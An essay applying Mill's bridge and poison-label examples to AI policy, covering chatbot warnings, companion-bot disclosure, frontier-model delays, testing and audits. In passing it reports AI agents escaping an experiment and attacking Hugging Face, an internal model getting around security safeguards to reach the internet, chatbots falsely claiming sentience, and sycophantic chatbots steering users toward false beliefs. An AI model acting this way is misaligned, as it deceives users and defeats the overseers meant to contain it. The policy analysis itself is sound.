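A nurse, a novelist, a poisoner and a suicidal teenager can all ask about lethal doses in the same words. Mill faced the same problem with the sale of poison, and he still rejected requiring a doctor's certificate because it would burden honest buyers too much. A chatbot that answers every medical question with "ask your doctor" is in effect imposing the same requirement. It would often be better for it to give the safe maximum dose and the signs of an overdose, which are enough for most innocent purposes, and withhold details that are useful mainly for killing someone.

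A company can also influence its users without refusing them anything. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* draws on Mill's view that people develop judgment only by making choices. A person who lets an AI recommend her car, investments and career may keep every option but gradually lose the ability to choose among them. If so, she takes this risk for herself too, and Mill would have her friends argue with her about it rather than stop her.

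### Whether compulsory warnings are coercive

Even a warning involves force if the law makes a company give it. In *Soft Paternalism*, Bill Glod accepts that an onlooker may briefly stop Mill's walker, but says "coercively imposed warnings raise thornier issues". As a libertarian, he would rather rely where possible on reputation, independent seals of approval and lawsuits, because regulation is costly and regulators may serve the industry they are supposed to control.

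A compulsory warning coerces the company, which faces a penalty for leaving it out, but hardly coerces the user, who can read it and carry on. Mill's defence of labels on poison applies to both, since he lets society regulate sellers and thinks no buyer could wish not to know of the danger. Glod's worry about cost still matters, but adding a single sentence to a screen costs little.

Mill's reply is less convincing for AI companions. A lonely man may know that he is talking to a program and want to forget it for an hour, much as a theatre audience wants to forget that it is watching actors. The company respects his judgment by telling him once, clearly. He learns nothing from repeated reminders, and he should be able to turn them off.

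A vague law may produce more warnings than users need. Skadden, a law firm, notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that California's law does not explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test. The firm suggests that companies may want to disclose that a chatbot is artificial even if they think many customers will realise it, because they could otherwise be sued.

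Warnings also may not work very well. Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who began with no opinion about some claim. The chatbot sometimes picked whatever reply would best support the opinion the user had just expressed. In some runs, the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This happened much less often when the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her. But it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the chatbot flattered her in more than about half of its replies, in which case she realized what it was doing.

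This is a mathematical model, and real people are not perfectly rational, so we can't use the results to estimate how many people a warning would save. The results do suggest that a warning may leave even a careful user at some risk. That alone is no reason to take the chatbot away from her. Mill wants people to be warned so that they can decide, and a warning has not failed just because someone hears it and takes the risk.

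But users don't choose to be deceived. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Mill thought society could regulate trade to prevent fraud, and a rule against such claims would give users better information while leaving them free to talk to a chatbot for as long as they like. The rule would not solve the whole problem, because in the simulation a chatbot that told only the truth could still mislead the user by choosing the truths she wanted to hear.

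## What the example supports in frontier AI policy

A chatbot user who understands a warning can usually protect himself. Most of the people a frontier model might endanger cannot protect themselves that way, so the case for restricting its developer has to rest on the harm principle rather than on Mill's bridge example. But the example still contains some good sense about preventing accidents. The onlooker acts before anybody falls, prefers warning to grabbing, holds on only briefly, and relies on somebody's inspection of the planks.

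### Acting before anyone is hurt

An onlooker who waited until the walker was in the river would show no extra respect for his liberty. Likewise, a government is no more liberal for waiting until a disaster to act on a dangerous industry. Early action is not illiberal in itself, though officials can abuse the power to take it.

Mill's remarks on preventing crime support this more directly than the bridge does, but they concern deliberate harm, so they fit developers imperfectly. His rules for public houses, later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, fit better. He thinks offences are especially likely to start there, so he would let only people of "known or vouched-for respectability" sell drink on the premises. He would also withdraw the licence if the keeper's "connivance or incapacity" repeatedly led to breaches of the peace.

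Because "incapacity" is a ground for withdrawing a licence, a landlord who cannot control his customers may lose his even if he is appalled by the fights. A developer that kept losing control of its AI agents would be in much the same position, however sincerely it regretted each escape.

Mill also limits this power. He rejects cutting the number of public houses just to make drink harder to get, because that would treat working people as children. By the same reasoning, a government could license developers to protect outsiders, but not to stop adults from using AI more than officials think is good for them.

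In a proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on Congress to let the government block dangerous models. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

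Mill would have understood the reason for that condition. An official can act to prevent a crime based only on a prediction, whereas a court must identify something that happened before it punishes anyone. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects disputes over these predictions and "many huge problems" with the power. He supports it anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

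### What a published warning can do

Mill's preference for warnings over force has a rough parallel in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

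These duties leave a company free to train and release its models, much as a label leaves a customer free to buy poison. They also work a little like Mill's register of poison sales. The company must record its precautions in advance so that others can check after an accident whether it took them.

But a warning protects only people who can act on it. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face in July that its agents were attacking, Hugging Face could have begun defending itself at once. Someone who reads in a safety framework that a company accepts a small chance of a catastrophe can do very little about it. He can refuse to use the company's products, but that will not protect him if somebody else uses them to help start a pandemic.

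The speed of reporting also matters. The July attack lasted about 60 hours, so a company that took the full 72 hours New York allows would have reported it after it ended, even if the 72 hours had started when the attack did. SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for the worst cases. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That is much more useful to bystanders, provided the developer notices the danger and the authority can act on it.

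The timing of the warning also depends on what triggers it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. He now proposes that companies also assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The July attack is a good argument for this change, since the agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released, and an assessment required only at release would have come too late.

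Publishing information can still help bystanders indirectly, because other people may act on it for them. Legislators can change the law, insurers can refuse cover, and engineers can work elsewhere. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He is not a neutral source on his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

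It is also slow, and it depends on rivals caring about the same recruits. So it makes sense to require information first, as Mill would, but also to consider stronger measures if a developer's own disclosures show that it is exposing the public to a serious risk.

### Testing before release

Feinberg would let an onlooker stop a walker temporarily to find out whether he knows about the danger. A government can stop a developer for a similar reason, though it needs to find out how dangerous the model is. In both cases a short delay does much less harm than a long one, so weaker evidence can justify it.

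At the federal level, even this is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If officials found something alarming on the last day, they could warn the company, but it could still release the model.

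Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework in September. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but keeping the rules secret is harder to defend. If testing became compulsory, companies would need to know how long it could take and what would happen if a model failed, and the public would need to know whether officials were treating all companies alike.

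A test before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. The July agents escaped during an experiment, and a thief can steal a model that nobody intends to sell. To address these dangers, the delay has to come before the company trains or uses the model.

### Anthropic's two delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two such delays. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

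The other delay concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of capabilities research for the first 14 days. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he recommends that the law require a longer wait for all companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with.

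Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones. The estimates assume that companies continue to observe the waiting periods while AI is rapidly accelerating its own development.

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
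| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay does much less. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to each new model, so its effects accumulate.

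All these figures are medians from wide ranges, produced by a computer model of events that have never happened. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The figures are still useful for checking the natural assumption that a six-week delay makes dangerous AI arrive six weeks later.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland may both be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead without much effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model.

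In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the company to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

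This criticism would be close to decisive if the only purpose of a delay were to postpone a catastrophe. But the onlooker holds the walker for half a minute to tell him about the planks, not because half a minute more of life is valuable. Similarly, the value of Anthropic's six weeks depends on how it uses them. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, on top of dozens who moved earlier. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones a catastrophe by three days at most.

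It is less clear what anyone will learn during the 14-day wait. The wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and Lifland thinks the practice will be useful. But the wait ends after 14 days, whatever the company has found out.

The comparison with the bridge is weakest here because both measures are voluntary. In Mill's example, someone else holds the person back, whereas Anthropic chose the length of each delay, decides whether its progress is satisfactory, and can change its mind. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That may be true, but relying on employees to do so is a poor substitute for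 letting an outsider check.

Voluntary restraint by one company also doesn't bind its rivals, and may not slow even that company much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites a group that found in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This delay is a little more like stopping at a bridge after seeing a broken plank. A specific failure gives the delay a definite purpose, because the company can find out how the model got around the safeguards and whether the repair works.

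### Who has inspected the bridge

Mill's onlooker can act in seconds because somebody has already "ascertained" that the bridge is unsafe. Much of the disagreement over frontier AI is about who should inspect it and what they would have to find to justify restricting it.

One proposal relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. In the process described in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), the company writes the argument and outside auditors examine it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has answered their concerns. This reverses the burden of proof in Mill's example, where someone has to show that the bridge is unsafe before anyone may use force. The reversal is reasonable when the danger is to other people, since the company knows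 most about its model and profits from it.

Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, nevertheless thinks safety cases are the wrong tool for now. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under heavy pressure to let the work continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and the companies that made them could then advertise the approval. He also points out that a company can be dangerous without deploying anything, if its security is so poor that others can steal its methods.

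These are strong objections to using safety cases alone, but weaker ones to having auditors at all, because an auditor can check many things without settling whether a model is safe. She can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it ignored a bad result, and who can copy the weights.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Elsewhere in the United States, companies have mostly made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, Center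 for AI Safety newsletter, 2026).

An annual audit is slow for this industry. If American companies are only a few months apart, a developer could overtake its rivals and fall behind again between two audits. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help, because these outsiders would have roughly the same access as employees and could check precautions as the company worked. Anthropic says it has begun working with some.

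No auditor will be able to say that a future model is certain to cause a catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to demand that certainty before restricting it. Mill needed near-certainty only because the walker was risking his own life, whereas a developer mostly puts others at risk.

Waiting for certainty would also take too long. A bridge with a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing at each crossing has a 59% chance of surviving five crossings, so a perfect record at that point would not show that it was safe. An engineer who found half the bolts missing could not predict which bus would bring the bridge down, but she would have ascertained a defect that other people could check. A repeated test in which a model escapes from its enclosure is evidence of this kind.

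Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and the companies' embarrassing security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. That seems right, but it supports slowing down to fix those failures better than it supports slowing down for any particular number of months.

It would be just as bad to require a company to prove with certainty that its model is harmless. As Amodei says, nobody can reduce a risk to precisely zero, so a company held to that standard could never release a model. The evidence of danger should be good enough to justify the particular restriction. An official who finds bolts missing from the bridge may be justified in closing it for a week, but if he has only heard a rumour, he may be justified only in sending the engineer to check.

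### When a short delay does not end

A libertarian may accept all this and still worry that a "temporary" hold will become permanent. Officials can always ask for one more test, and they have reason to, because people will blame them for releasing a model that does harm but will hardly notice if their delay holds up a cure. Mill's warning about preventive power applies especially to a hold that officials can renew themselves.

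Some supporters of AI fear a long stop for a different reason. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment, which would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. On this view, a pause would probably cause a long slump that continued after officials lifted it. This is some reason not to stop the whole industry for years, but little reason not to hold back one model for a month, a delay that investors in medicines routinely accept.

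Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she says, people will not forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear that a stop would last forever, but it does not help a patient for whom five years would be too long. Westover, who wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does, concedes that holds based on safety cases might last too long.

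A better reply to the libertarian is to give each hold an end date and a test for lifting it. Suppose a model has broken out of its test environment. An agency could block its release for 60 days and lift the hold sooner if outside testers repeated the experiment and the new safeguards worked. After 60 days the hold would end unless the agency published evidence that the problem remained, and the company could challenge that evidence in court.

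The date keeps officials from putting off a decision indefinitely, but without the test, the hold may end while the model is as dangerous as ever, as could happen under Anthropic's 14-day wait. Westover's preferred stopgap, a rule against using any model less than six months old for AI research, has the same weakness. But it shows that a permanent rule doesn't have to hold any model back permanently, since each becomes available on a date everyone knows in advance.

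Companies also have to be able to pass the test. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a hold that lasts until someone does so is, for now, a ban. A ban might be justified if the danger were great enough, but its supporters would have to defend it as a ban, with all its drawbacks, and could not rely on the easier case for a brief stop. Lifland says openly that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, probably under an international agreement, and he would like AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

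Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yet he would let an agency extend the waiting period "substantially" beyond 90 days. Such an extension needs the same safeguards as the original hold, or the libertarian's worry will be justified.

Policymakers would be wise to settle these details before an emergency, because officials responding to a model's escape will have little time to draft an appeals procedure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers controlling the speed of AI development to halting it, but complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. He expects policymakers to try it eventually, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.
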